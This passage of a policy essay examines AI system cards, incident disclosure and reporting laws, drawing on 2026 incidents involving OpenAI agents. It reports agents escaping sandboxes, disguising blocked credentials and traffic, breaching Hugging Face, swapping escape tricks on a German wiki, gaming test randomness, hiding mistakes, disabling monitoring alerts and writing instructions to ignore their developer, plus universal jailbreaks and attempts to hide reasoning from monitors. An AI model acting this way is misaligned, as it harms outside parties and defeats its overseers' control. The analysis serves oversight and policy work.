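The 75.2% figure overstates how much the cards disclose, because the study looked for safety-related keywords and many cards offer only a general disclaimer, such as "may generate harmful content". That is true of every language model, so a company that wants to build a customer-service bot can't learn from it which requests cause trouble, how often they do, or whether a determined user can get past the model's refusals. Many cards also omit which other models helped to produce the training data, so a company that adopts the model can't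 tell whether it has inherited another model's faults.

Chae and colleagues found practically no relationship between a model's downloads and the amount of safety documentation it had, even though a popular model has more users who might complain about a bad card. The amount depended mostly on who had made the model. Meta and Google tended to write more about safety, whereas the cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained relatively little. This is evidence against the idea that customers' choices will push developers to disclose more, at least where the product is free.

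Outsiders can fill some of the gaps in system cards by downloading open-weight models and testing them for as long as they like. CAISI, a US government testing centre, tested GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai this way. It found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models used for comparison, but was possibly harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI added that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards anyway. Testing what an open-weight model can do without safeguards is therefore more informative than measuring how often it refuses.

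### Will system cards get worse?

There are good reasons to expect system cards to become less reliable. If models become more dangerous, an honest card will contain worse news and governments will be more willing to intervene, so a developer will have more to lose by publishing it. Developers racing each other will keep more technical secrets, and their cards will increasingly cite private evidence that readers have to take on trust. Outsiders will also have less time to examine each card before the next model arrives.

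AI models may also end up writing much of the text in system cards. This will be most dangerous while their drafts are good enough for tired staff to approve but still contain serious mistakes. Before then, people will check the drafts because they are obviously bad, and once the drafts are excellent, checking will matter less.

Automation could also improve the cards. Models can repeat an experiment under dozens of conditions and read thousands of transcripts, more than any human team would get through. As the stakes rise, developers may assign more staff to the reports, and journalists, regulators and competitors will have stronger reasons to look for errors. Laws like California's make it harder for a company to stop publishing the cards.

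The amount of documentation has grown. Campsie and colleagues collected 22 model and system cards, and the system cards averaged about 30,700 words, which takes about two hours to read at 250 words a minute. Very few customers will spend that long, so most people's knowledge of a card comes from a handful of specialists who read it in full. A developer could also bury a bad result more easily in 30,000 words than in two pages.

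The length of system cards is a poor guide to whether they are improving. A better sign would be if developers began to state in advance which results would stop or delay a release, name the exact version they tested, and say how long outsiders had to test it. This information would reveal little to attackers or competitors, so developers can't easily cite secrecy as a reason to omit it.

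## Which risks does a release-time document miss?

Even an excellent system card describes only what the developer knows on release day about one model, in the form customers receive. It therefore misses undiscovered weaknesses, harm the model does before release, harm to people who never chose to use it, and known weaknesses that nobody can fix. The clearest example so far of harm that a card could not have prevented came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face within days of OpenAI publishing its full card for GPT-5.6 Sol.

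### Weaknesses that tests had not revealed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that can work on a single problem for hours or days. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had missed.

In one case, the model was working on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack. The competition's instructions were to submit on the public site GitHub, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox should have prevented this, but the model found a way out after an hour of searching. Earlier models had stopped at this point. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but rival entrants had already seen the method, and six successive record-setting entries cite it. In another case, a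 scanner detected an access credential and blocked the model, so the model disguised the credential and carried on.

Short tests can easily miss such behaviour. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model has a 0.1% chance of breaking out of its restrictions in any given hour. A one-hour test will show this about once in 1,000 runs, but in a job that lasts 100 hours the chance is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

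Real tests may be even less informative, because the chance varies from hour to hour. If a model needs an hour to find a hole in its sandbox, testers who stop it after 30 minutes will never see it escape, however often they repeat the test.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long jobs, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them. OpenAI judged the failures they missed minor, though in one the model tried to kill every process it could on the machine it was using, and failed only because the command timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. It published no rates, so outsiders can't tell how much safer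 the model became.

If OpenAI had written a system card for this model from its original tests, it would have left out these failures in good faith. A closely monitored trial period is a better way to find such weaknesses, and it gives the developer more to put in the eventual card.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face was the victim of models that OpenAI had not released or was running without their usual safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May, while the company was training several research models for internal use. Many of the agents had no permission to use the internet or communicate with each other, but they discovered that they could do both through an internal service for installing software. An agent left the first note for others on May 12, and another reached the internet on May 26.

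A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled the later security incident did not know how significant it was. On July 4, the agents' activity brought the service down. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests without understanding what the agents had been using the service for. By July 8, the agents were communicating and reaching the internet again.

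The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Before the breach, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. Agents searched for answers on other companies' systems. Some refused to take part, but others went ahead even after noting in their reasoning that they were probably exceeding their task. On July 9, the day OpenAI published the full GPT-5.6 card, an agent broke into someone else's application on the cloud platform Modal. Between July 11 and 13, agents took over dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and some private data.

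Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on July 16. On July 19, OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity on its own systems, and the next day it linked that activity to the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Was the card wrong?

OpenAI had written in the card that Sol and the cheaper Terra could find vulnerabilities, but "were unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets" in its tests. It therefore rated them below "Critical", the highest level in its risk framework. One way to reach that level is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. After the breach, AI safety experts argued that OpenAI's models had reached that level, Platformer reported in *A big week for AI denialism*.

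The breach does not clearly refute the card. It came mainly from an internal research model, which OpenAI (2026) described in its first account, on July 21, as even more capable than Sol. Agents running Sol played a smaller part, reproducing one of the attacks and copying private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI had also made the models less likely to refuse and left out the filters it uses in its products, to measure the most they could do. In a later test, OpenAI found that models could be more than 100 times less prone to compromise its infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. During the breach, agents in separate runs also pooled their discoveries, which the tests in the card do not seem to have allowed for. It is also debatable whether Hugging Face was a hardened target.

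Still, the breach makes the card less reassuring. OpenAI's statement about its tests may have been accurate, but it was a poor guide to what a group of similar agents would do with fewer restrictions and plenty of time. The card did contain some warning signs. The UK AI Security Institute had reported that Sol completed a simulated attack on a company's network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. When the institute gave Sol an impossible task, the model ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert. A careful reader could have concluded that Sol might go out of bounds when it got stuck, but would not have learned that a stronger model was already doing so.

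By August 25, OpenAI had not amended the claim about hardened targets or mentioned the breach in the card. It had, however, updated the card on August 3, almost two weeks after acknowledging its part in the breach, to add results from an automated system that attacks its models. Three days later, it published a card for an updated version of Sol and again rated the model below Critical because its measured capabilities were similar to those of the July version. That card's cybersecurity section does not mention the breach. OpenAI did not need to retract accurate test results, but it could have added a sentence with a link to tell readers that Sol had since taken part in a real attack.

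### Why a better card would not have helped

If OpenAI had published a flawless card for Sol on July 9, it would not have covered the main attacker, which OpenAI never planned to release. Hugging Face would have had two days to respond before agents got into its servers. It could not have protected itself by choosing another model, because it was not deciding whether to buy or use Sol. The agents used flaws that were unknown at the time, so a warning about capable models would not have told Hugging Face what to repair. Hugging Face could have tightened its security in general, but it already had good reason to do that because it hosts other people's software.

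The measures that might have worked were internal to OpenAI. The company already had monitors that read its models' reasoning but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what had happened. But even a mediocre monitor would have been much more likely to stop the agents than a public document about a different model.

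OpenAI had already learned from the long-running model that persistent agents look for ways out of a sandbox, but it had deliberately left the resulting safeguards out of the cybersecurity tests. It now requires monitoring of every evaluation and every trial-and-error training run in which models at Sol's level or above use tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI also built more isolated sandboxes, locked away the main model and delayed some of its training runs. Outsiders have only the company's word for most of this, but these changes to how it runs its models can protect people who never read a system card.

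Disclosure was more useful to defenders after the attack, because details of a real attack give them specific flaws to look for, which a system card rarely does. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that on July 25 Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release details of the attack so that others in the industry could study them. He also asked it to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence.

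### People who never chose the product

Hugging Face at least had security staff who could respond to the attack. The agents also used credentials exposed online to get into four accounts on four other services, OpenAI reported on July 28. They relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read from the other two. The owners of these accounts may never have used an OpenAI product. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card advises supervising coding agents during long tasks, but the owners couldn't do that because somebody else was running the agents.

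After a model's release, disclosure may still fail to prevent harm because the person who reads the model card may not be the person who gets hurt. Suppose an agent saves its user $100 a day but exposes her to an expected loss of $5 a day and strangers to an expected loss of $200 a day. A perfectly informed user who thinks only of herself will still run the agent because she gains $95 a day, even though society as a whole loses $105. A clearer warning won't change her decision unless she cares about the strangers or somebody makes her pay for the damage.

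### Known weaknesses without a remedy

Jailbreaks are one weakness that developers can disclose but not eliminate. Before GPT-5.6's release, the UK AI Security Institute tested the model's safeguards in several rounds. In every round it found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, meaning ones that work for many forbidden requests. It often needed only hours to develop them, and they appeared to leave the model's skills intact. OpenAI worked to block each one the institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

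Unlike ordinary attackers, the institute could read the safety monitor's reasoning, knew the exact wording of the rules and saw immediately when a filter had flagged something, so real attackers would probably need longer. OpenAI's repairs also help against specific attacks. The best universal jailbreak found by its own automated search at first succeeded on 10% of tasks with the safeguards on, and on none after further changes. But OpenAI acknowledges that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model.

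A company that builds a product on GPT-5.6 can respond to this disclosure by limiting what the model can do, but a hospital worried about criminals using the model can't. The finding matters most to the developer while it is still deciding whether to release the model.

OpenAI also disclosed a weakness whose cause it did not yet know. It instructed models to write their reasoning in unusual ways, such as without certain words, to test whether they could hide their thinking from a monitor. When the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Sol followed these instructions 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. The rate is still low, but the increase is a concern for the type of monitoring OpenAI now relies on to prevent another breach.

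### What developers reveal about internal use

Developers do disclose some of what happens inside their companies. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI described Sol copying login credentials to another machine without permission, and changing a research draft to falsely claim that it had verified an equation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed its staff's wide use of Claude Mythos Preview during the later stages of the model's development. But no standard procedure exists for reporting on internal models, so developers choose what to mention.

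Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on four subjects:

| Subject | Examples of what a developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research skills; how much computing power goes to internal models |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction; how much of their work on training systems an expert reviews |
| Safeguards | What monitoring is in place; whether anyone has tried to get a model past it |
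| Governance | Which uses are forbidden; who has access; how staff respond to alarming behaviour |

Developers have reasonable objections to publishing all this. Figures on computing power could reveal a company's research strategy, and news of a sudden shift towards internal use might push rivals to speed up. Describing how models help train their successors could give away trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish rounded figures and general summaries, delay some announcements, and give sensitive details only to regulators or to outsiders who sign confidentiality agreements.

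The security objection is more serious, since attackers or misaligned models could use a description of the safeguards to get around them. OpenAI found that some agents in the Hugging Face breach had read ExploitGym's paper and code online to work out how the benchmark checked answers. Most agents already had the answer they needed, but the published version also checked how a model had obtained it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version did not include the check. A future model could study a detailed public account of its monitors in the same way, which is a good reason to keep some details confidential.

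When the full report is confidential, the public depends on whoever receives it. Before the breach, OpenAI could truthfully have told the public that it monitored most of its internal coding agents. A regulator with a full list of what OpenAI did and didn't monitor could have asked why it wasn't monitoring the cybersecurity tests. But asking would have protected Hugging Face only if OpenAI had then turned the monitors on.

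Existing laws would not reliably produce a list of known weaknesses in the AI models that developers use internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, reviewed the law as of January 2026. Laws in California and New York explicitly cover internal use but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. Both states require quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but require neither the underlying test data nor an independent check. Under a proposed federal law, regulators could take enforcement action only after a developer had released a system outside the company. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site.

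Internal models also change constantly, while the reports describe them at fixed times. The first note and the last day of the Hugging Face intrusion were 62 days apart, so that whole period could have fallen between two quarterly summaries.

It is also unclear whether a model still being tested counts as internally deployed. Kwon and Casper exclude tools that a company is still building, and Charnock and colleagues focus on models that do important work for the company, such as writing code or evaluating other models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, so a disclosure rule based on either definition could miss them unless it also covered training and evaluation.

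### Three disclosure fallacies

Shen and colleagues identify three fallacies in rules that make developers disclose their training data. Lawmakers assume that the required information will serve the rule's purpose, that developers will comply, and that publication will change developers' behaviour or the public's understanding. All three assumptions can also be wrong for disclosures about model weaknesses, but not to the same extent.

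Asking for the wrong information is an even bigger problem when a law covers weaknesses than when it covers training data. If a summary of training data is too vague to show whether a developer copied a novelist's book, lawmakers can demand more detail, because the developer has the data. But no law can make a developer list a weakness it hasn't found. Lawmakers can, however, avoid tying the duty to disclose to a model's release, since that would leave out models a company never plans to sell.

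Compliance is easier to check for released models than for training data. Outsiders rarely see the data, but anyone with access to a model can test whether it behaves as the developer claims. Outsiders can't run this test on internal models. The public learned of the July breach because the victim noticed and disclosed it, four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the public would have depended on OpenAI or its staff to reveal what had happened.

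Whether publication changes anything depends partly on who gets hurt. A developer benefits from training on a novelist's book, so admitting it gives the company little reason to stop. When an agent deletes customers' files, the developer and its customers both want the problem fixed, even if few customers read the warning. Strangers whose computers an agent attacks have much less influence over the developer, particularly if customers like the agent's persistence. OpenAI made major changes to protect such outsiders in the summer of 2026, but only after its agents had broken into another company.

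## Do reporting duties make developers disclose failures in time?

Hugging Face's security staff noticed the attack on their servers, so the company could warn others without waiting for OpenAI. The owner of a small website may never find out whose agents are causing trouble, in which case everyone depends on the developer to report it. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, and OpenAI disclosed this only after outside researchers had found it.

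### The German wiki

DseWiki, a wiki for German-speaking programmers, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that, from May 24, agents posted there roughly 17,000 times under more than 3,700 names, including "OpenAIResearcher". The agents were working on timed tasks that involved looking things up on the web, and they used the wiki to share answers and links. Some tried to predict the next questions by working out how the test generated its random choices. Others shared ways of escaping their sandboxes, including a trick that made blocked requests look like traffic to a legitimate address on Microsoft's cloud. When a moderator began deleting the posts in June, backup pages appeared. Willison's timeline, based on the researchers' report, begins earlier, on May 11, with test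 edits on a different wiki.

On June 21, visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco started browsing DseWiki the way a person would. The agents' editing stopped the next day, so somebody at OpenAI had probably found the wiki and stopped them. The public learned about it on September 4, 75 days after that first visit, when researchers published a report. Two of them, Cormac Slade Byrd and Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, told Reuters they had found the activity in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents.

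OpenAI confirmed its role on September 5. Reuters had reported, based partly on two anonymous sources, that OpenAI learned of the incident weeks earlier. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, and a spokesperson said the company had acted in good faith. Gizmodo asked whether OpenAI had known about the wiki before Reuters got in touch, and had received no answer when it published *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. But OpenAI's explanation for its silence makes sense only if someone there already knew about the wiki.

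The explanation was that OpenAI had historically treated misalignment as a research question and described it in publications such as system cards. It saw the wiki as another example of behaviour it had already documented in its coding agents and in GPT-5.6. This is partly reasonable, because the GPT-5.6 card warned that the model sometimes circumvents restrictions, and customers would have learned little from another example. But a general warning doesn't help someone whose website is filling up with strange posts. The operator of DseWiki spent hours cleaning up. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters that OpenAI had not been in touch.

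OpenAI wrote that developers needed standards for sharing "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment properties of our models". A system card describes properties, which help people decide whether and how to use a model, but people an agent has already harmed need to hear about the incident.

OpenAI handled the Hugging Face breach differently, treating it as a security incident and publishing an account the day after linking the attack to its own agents. But Hugging Face had announced the intrusion five days earlier, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long. The case is therefore weak evidence that calling something a security incident gets it disclosed quickly.

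Disclosure tended to be late where no victim spoke up. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after third parties had reported them. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers still finding more affected sites a week after the wiki report. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI had also recently reported incidents months after they happened.

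### OpenAI's answer: a voluntary framework

On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will track, investigate and disclose misalignment, including any breach of a model's instructions or safety constraints. The framework applies to training and testing as well as deployment, so it could cover models that never get a system card. It does not commit OpenAI to publishing every odd output. OpenAI says it favours disclosure even when it is unsure how much an incident matters. It has not yet developed objective criteria, and hopes to do so with other developers, researchers and regulators.

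Any OpenAI employee can open a case by flagging an incident. Safety and alignment staff then look into what happened, what they still don't know and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and senior members of those teams decide how to handle it. According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, each case goes on one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases go on a slower track. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* found no fixed timetable for these. An employee who wants an incident disclosed but is overruled can take it to senior leadership.

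Each report should explain what happened, whether it caused harm, how OpenAI discovered it and how far the investigation went. It should also give OpenAI's interpretation, list important unanswered questions and describe what the company is doing about the behaviour, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. OpenAI will publish even if it hasn't fully fixed the problem. In October, for example, it disclosed that agents had weakened an internal monitoring system and turned off its alerts, although it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation", according to Ghaffary's (2026) *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*.

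Early publication gives other developers more time to look for the same behaviour in their own models. Some early reports will turn out to be wrong or incomplete, but publishing early is usually still worthwhile as long as OpenAI updates them.

OpenAI published six reports with the framework. Financial Express lists when OpenAI discovered each case, so readers can calculate how long OpenAI took to disclose it.

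| What happened | Discovered in 2026 | Days until publication |
|---|---|---|
| Agents put a shared workbook on public file-hosting sites, despite an instruction to use only local files | April 16 | 153 |
| A model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it in an answer | May 25 | 114 |
| A model used an API key (a kind of password for software) that someone had exposed online, then made up the earnings figures it couldn't find | May 25 | 114 |
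| Models swapped messages across separate training samples through Artifactory, OpenAI's internal software repository | May 25 | 114 |
| Models hid mistakes during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9 | 69 |
| An unreleased model in the Astra family wrote instructions into its own task summaries, some telling it to ignore its developer | August 9 | 38 |

The average wait for disclosure was about 100 days. OpenAI's deadline for simple cases is twelve business days, or roughly two and a half weeks, so it would disclose those cases much faster than before if it met the deadline. But a disclosure deadline doesn't make anyone notice a problem sooner. The earliest upload happened in October 2025, but OpenAI didn't discover it until the following May. It discovered the hidden mistakes on July 9, the day it published the full GPT-5.6 card, so the card might have omitted them even if OpenAI had included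 every problem it knew about.

These six cases are weak evidence of how often or how badly OpenAI's models misbehave. OpenAI warned that they were individual instances and did not reflect the full range or severity of what the framework covers. A company choosing its first examples also has a reason to prefer mild ones.

The bigger weakness is that the framework sets firm deadlines for the simplest cases but none for complex ones. The slow track is generally for complex cases that involve third parties, and OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach would have gone on it. The wiki might have too, since it involved other people's websites. If an agent has found a flaw in somebody's server, publishing the details before the owner can repair it would invite further attacks. That justifies delaying publication of the details, but the owner should still be told promptly. OpenAI says it may issue an initial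 notice before an investigation is complete, which would help a lot if it committed to doing so routinely and by a set deadline.

OpenAI also decides for itself which cases to disclose. If senior leaders decide against disclosure, the framework gives an employee no further appeal, and outsiders won't know the case existed. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, said the company was acting voluntarily because no industry-wide framework with explicit disclosure standards existed. That is a fair description of misalignment in general, but some legal rules on incidents were already in place.

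### What the law makes developers report

California, New York and the EU set reporting deadlines much shorter than the 75 days between the first visit from OpenAI's network and the public report on the wiki. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares how their rules define an incident. The definition matters at least as much as the deadline, because no deadline applies to an event that falls outside the definition.

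| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force from January 1, 2027 | Safety chapter has applied to signatories since August 2025 |
| Reportable events | "Critical safety incidents" | Same definition as California's | Serious cybersecurity breaches; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Five days for a breach; 15 days for serious harm |
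| Recipient | California Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in urgent cases | State authorities | EU AI Office and national authorities |

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds of critical safety incident that developers must report in California. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The third is a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

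The wiki clearly doesn't meet the conditions that depend on death, injury or catastrophe, but the deception clause is a closer call. Some of the agents shared a trick for disguising blocked requests as permitted ones, which looks a lot like using deception to get around a developer's controls, and nothing suggests that OpenAI had designed the lookup tasks to provoke this. The harder question is whether the behavior showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. One could argue that it did, because agents secretly coordinating and swapping escape methods are exactly what people worried about loss of control have in mind, or that it didn't, because the agents were only cheating on lookup tasks. OpenAI could probably have defended a decision not to report, though a court might eventually have disagreed.

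Even the Hugging Face breach doesn't easily fit California's definition, because nobody died or was injured. It too might have been reportable only under the deception clause, and lawyers could argue over whether a cybersecurity test counts as one designed to provoke deception.

New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would not have made a difference to the wiki, because the RAISE Act uses California's definition of an incident and so requires faster reports of the same events. An earlier version of the act would have been even less use here, since it tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

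The European rules come closest to contradicting OpenAI's claim that it had no clear standard to follow. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that OpenAI had signed the whole code of practice, including its reporting deadlines. But it also concluded that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts didn't neatly fit any of the code's categories. The EU's AI Act has the same gap, because its definition of a serious incident mostly covers harm that has already happened. Hours of unpaid cleanup are a harm, but they hardly count as "serious harm to property".

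A report under the code would also have gone to officials, not the public. This is fine if the officials can warn the victims or make the developer fix the problem. But a report that stays in a file in Brussels doesn't help a wiki operator in Germany or another developer whose agents are about to do the same thing.

### When does a company know?

The EU deadlines run from the moment a developer becomes aware of an incident. If the wiki had been reportable, OpenAI and the authorities could have disagreed by weeks about when OpenAI became aware of it. If the visitor on June 21 was an OpenAI employee who understood what the agents had done, a 15-day deadline would have expired on July 6, five days before agents got into Hugging Face's servers. If awareness only starts when senior leaders hear about the problem, the deadline could have fallen much later, and managers would have a reason not to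 ask about possible incidents.

Someone also has to notice the incident. Automated monitors catch a lot, but Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents. On the wiki, a moderator had noticed the traffic and was deleting posts before the visits from OpenAI's network began. OpenAI might have come sooner if strangers had had an easy way to report suspicious agents to developers. A complaint form for users wouldn't have helped much, since the moderator wasn't a user and may not have known which company to complain to.

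A regulator is even less likely to notice an incident, because neither California nor New York independently checks what developers report. Kwon and Casper note that New York requires developers to register, so officials know whom to watch, but registration doesn't show which models a company is running internally. An incident that harms no one outside the company may therefore reach the authorities only if the company or one of its employees reports it.

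Legal protection for those employees is uneven. California's law protects certain whistleblowers, but Kwon and Casper found no such protection in New York's law, even though it sets the shorter deadline and employees are best placed to reveal that a company has missed it. Employees who report internally also run risks. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that fear of being identified and punished is a main reason people in other industries don't report incidents, and that the fear persists even when reports are anonymous. OpenAI's escalation route leads to the company's own senior leadership, so it probably won't reassure every employee.

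### Inquiries, but not findings

By early September, American officials had taken an interest in OpenAI's conduct, mainly because of the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web said that California's attorney general was reportedly investigating the breach and that 15 states had demanded that evidence about it be preserved. Neither step is a finding that OpenAI broke a law. States make such demands early so that the evidence still exists if they later decide to bring a case.

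Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who has campaigned on AI regulation, asked whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, and whether this proved the need for mandatory rules, according to Fortune (2026). An investigation could answer the first question. The wiki incident only partly supports the argument for mandatory rules. The voluntary system failed, but the mandatory rules already in force might not have required a report either. Lawmakers who want to learn of similar cases will have to change the definition of an incident as well as make disclosure compulsory.

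Vague definitions have caused trouble in other industries. According to Wei and Heim, the US road safety regulator left it unclear which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over. Manufacturers denied that there were defects, answered requests in confusing language and insisted that the problems had nothing to do with safety. One later recalled cars for the same faults the regulator had identified.

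Data-breach laws had a similar loophole. Some states exempted companies from notifying anyone about stolen data if it was encrypted, and companies used the exemption even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole, according to research by Kesari that Wei and Heim cite. California's reporting exception for deception during a test designed to elicit it might be an equivalent loophole for AI. It makes sense not to require a report every time a red team succeeds, but a developer could be tempted to describe much of its training as that kind of test.

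### What makes reports prevent the next failure

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, dams and healthcare. They found that a reporting system can help people learn from failures or hold companies responsible for them, but few systems do both. People who expect to be fined for reporting their own mistakes have a good reason to keep quiet, but if reports never have consequences, a company can keep reporting the same failure without fixing it.

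American aviation has separate systems for mandatory and voluntary reports. Airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots and other staff can also report mistakes and close calls to a voluntary system run by NASA, which can't punish them. NASA removes the names, and the FAA can't use the reports for enforcement, with some exceptions. The voluntary system has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has revealed hazards that nobody had learned of by other means.

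Railways tried to copy aviation's safety reporting programme with much less success. Only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies joined their version, also run by NASA, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. AI companies may well behave more like the railroads, because they compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. The AI industry also has hardly any unions, which help to run some of the FAA's other programmes. A regulator that worked as closely with AI developers as the FAA does with airlines might also become too sympathetic to them.

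The case for including near misses is still strong. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, and less than 1% did major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times as common as harmful events. At that ratio, an industry with three serious accidents a year would have about 900 near misses. A regulator that collected only the accidents would have three cases to learn from and might wait years to see a pattern. Near misses matter even more for AI catastrophes, which have no past cases to study. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near-miss reports.

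The wiki was a near miss in this sense. Nobody lost much, but it showed that OpenAI's agents would team up on other people's websites and share ways around their restrictions, weeks before agents did far more damage at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the two incidents were separate, so stopping one would not necessarily have stopped the other. But a safety engineer would still have wanted to know about the wiki before running the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident.

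Nobody could read a report on every small misstep, however. If GPT-5.6 Sol circumvents restrictions in one task in 400, as thezvi estimated, a million tasks a day would produce 2,500 reports a day. It would make more sense for developers to publish regular counts of familiar failures and to write individual reports about new kinds of behaviour or cases that affect an outsider. Those counts would still need a rule for whether repeated failures are one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. For example, 17,000 posts on a wiki could be counted either way.

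Severe incidents probably need a compulsory two-stage report, as Wei and Heim suggest. The developer would send a short notice soon after discovering the incident and explain it later. That would suit cases like the wiki, where the people affected can act on a few basic facts (whose agents they are, what they did and whether they have stopped) long before anyone understands why the agents did it.

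Sending the report to someone with power also seems to help. In the same research by Kesari, requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. This is more than the 6.1% that Romanosky and colleagues estimated for breach laws in general, but the studies used different data and methods, so the gap may not mean much. Wei and Heim suggest that companies may have become more careful because they feared the attorneys general, which would mean the requirement worked partly by preventing breaches.

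A report prevents harm only if somebody investigates the cause, changes something and checks that the change worked. OpenAI discovered the messages in Artifactory on May 25, 47 days before its agents got into Hugging Face. The agents had reached the internet through an internal software service, apparently also Artifactory. Had the new framework been in force, with its 12 business days counted from the discovery, OpenAI would have had to publish a report by about June 10.

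Hugging Face could probably not have done much with that report. But writing it would have required somebody at OpenAI to find out what the agents were using the service for and to say what the company was doing about it. The security team did not know about that use when it rebuilt the service in July. A deadline might have forced the people who had seen the messages to talk to the people who ran the service. Or the alignment team might have met the deadline with a short post that nobody in security read.

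## Can disclosure increase risk?

Some disclosures may make things worse, while a report that nobody in the security team reads does no good but little damage. A published weakness can help attackers, and managers who have warned everyone about a danger may feel freer to take the risk. Companies that are open about weaknesses may get into more trouble than secretive ones. A company may also publish more about its risks while withdrawing a promise to act on them.

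### Helping attackers

Software security researchers have argued for decades about whether someone who finds a flaw in a program should publish it at once, tell only the company that makes the program, or keep quiet. Supporters of publishing argue that companies put off repairs that cost money and win no customers, but have to hurry once customers know about the flaw. Customers can also protect themselves in the meantime, for example by switching off the vulnerable feature. Secrecy may protect them less than it seems to, since an attacker may already have found the flaw. Opponents argue that publication also informs every other attacker, and some may exploit the flaw before the company's engineers can fix it.

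The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the company privately and sets a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish the flaw even if the company hasn't released a fix.

There is good evidence that publication speeds up repairs. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If that likelihood stays constant over time, the average wait for a patch falls to 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40% of what it would have been. The number of attacks before the patch is the attack rate multiplied by the wait, so

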